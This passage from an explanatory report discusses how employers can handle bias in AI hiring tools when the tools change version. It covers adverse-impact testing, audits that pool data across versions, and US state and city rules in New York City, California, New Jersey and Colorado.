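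A safer approach is to find the cause of the difference and decide whether that factor belongs in the score. Suppose the model gives higher scores for an unbroken work history, which women are less likely to have, and the ratings in the archive set show that employment gaps do not predict performance. The employer can remove that feature because it is irrelevant to the job, and would have the same reason to remove it if it lowered men's scores instead. Instructing a vendor to retrain until the ratio passes 0.80 is much riskier. Choosing the model with the smallest group difference from several equally accurate ones carries a level of risk between the two, and the employer should get legal advice before writing that rule into its change plan.

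Refusing to measure group rates would leave less evidence that the employer had considered race, but it would not solve the dilemma, because applicants' lawyers can calculate the rates themselves. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that class actions often depend on such statistics, and that an employer that waits for a lawsuit will find the problem when it costs far more to fix.

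### State and city rules when a tool changes

In January 2025, the EEOC took down its online guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found it still missing 14 months later. States and cities have written their own rules, but Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a shift from mandatory audits toward disclosure.

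| Rule | Main requirement | When the tool changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent bias audit less than a year old, with a public summary | No express duty to repeat the audit early | In force; the city has enforced it since July 2023 |
| California, civil-rights regulations | Records for four years; no compulsory audit, but bias testing counts as evidence | Old tests are weaker evidence about a new version | In force since October 2025 |
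| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules | Employers are liable for unjustified disparate impact, including from automated tools | No audit schedule; the employer answers for each version's results | In force since December 2025 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Notices to applicants, human review and records for three years; no audit | The vendor must tell the employer about material updates | Takes effect January 1, 2027; state enforcement is on hold |

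Only New York City requires an audit, and its law leaves unclear whether an audit of one version covers the next. An employer may not use a tool unless an auditor has examined "such tool" within the past year. The city has not defined when an update creates a new tool, so an employer that interprets "such tool" broadly can use twelve versions on one audit. Correcting a typo surely does not create a new tool, but changing the base model under the same product name arguably does.

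That audit may also contain the pooling error. Auditors normally use a tool's historical data, so for a tool with several versions, the published figure can be the misleading 0.85 rather than version 2's 0.70. The city sets no minimum ratio, so even a published 0.70 would not bar the tool. An employer that wants an informative audit should ask the auditor to report each version separately.

California leaves testing to employers but gives them a reason to test each update. In a discrimination case, the state's regulations make the quality, recency and scope of the employer's testing relevant, along with the results and the employer's response to them. A test of a procedure's January version would still count in a dispute about its June version, but a lawyer could easily attack the test as out of date. Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027,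 according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

New Jersey is one of several states that rely on disparate-impact liability. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, reported in August 2026 that New Jersey and New York had recently expanded it and that Illinois and Maryland had written it into statute. Texas has taken the opposite position for AI systems. National Law Review explains that under the Texas law, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove an intent to discriminate.

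The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) deals with updates most directly. It defines a material update as one that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or its intended use. This covers changes to model parameters and default settings, but not bug fixes that leave the outputs essentially unchanged. The developer must notify employers "within a reasonable time", so the notice could arrive after the update. A company that doesn't know its general-purpose model is being used in a hiring tool does not count as a developer, so if it changes the model without announcing it, only the hiring vendor has a duty to tell the employer.

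Rejected applicants in Colorado will be able to ask for the tool's version number, if it has one, which would help them base a claim on a single version. In a state discrimination case, a court must assign the employer and the developer each their share of the fault. Contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. An employer will therefore need its version log to show that a group difference began with the vendor's update rather than with its own prompt edit or cutoff.

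The stricter law that Colorado replaced would have required impact assessments, annual reviews, and a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial change, according to Proskauer. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

Employers cannot yet be sure when Colorado will enforce even the narrower version. *Minute Order* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), issued in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI, bars the state attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The order also covers replacement legislation. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, but Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reported on December 3 that they were not yet final. Colorado's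 ordinary discrimination law remains in force.

### Compliance with the audit law

New York City's experience suggests that an audit requirement does little without active enforcement. In December 2025, the state comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced its audit law, Local Law 144. National Law Review reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff examined 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed.

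The sample is small, and the possible violations are unproven, since an employer without a posted audit might not use a covered tool. But the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants can seldom tell whether software scored them, let alone whether anyone audited the version used.

Weak enforcement by a city does not protect an employer from private lawsuits. Lynn Clements of the consulting firm Berkshire Associates told SHRM that applicants' lawyers will keep challenging procedures with significant adverse impact, particularly when the validity evidence is "weak or outdated". An employer that has tested only the January version will have trouble showing that it has strong, current evidence for the June version.
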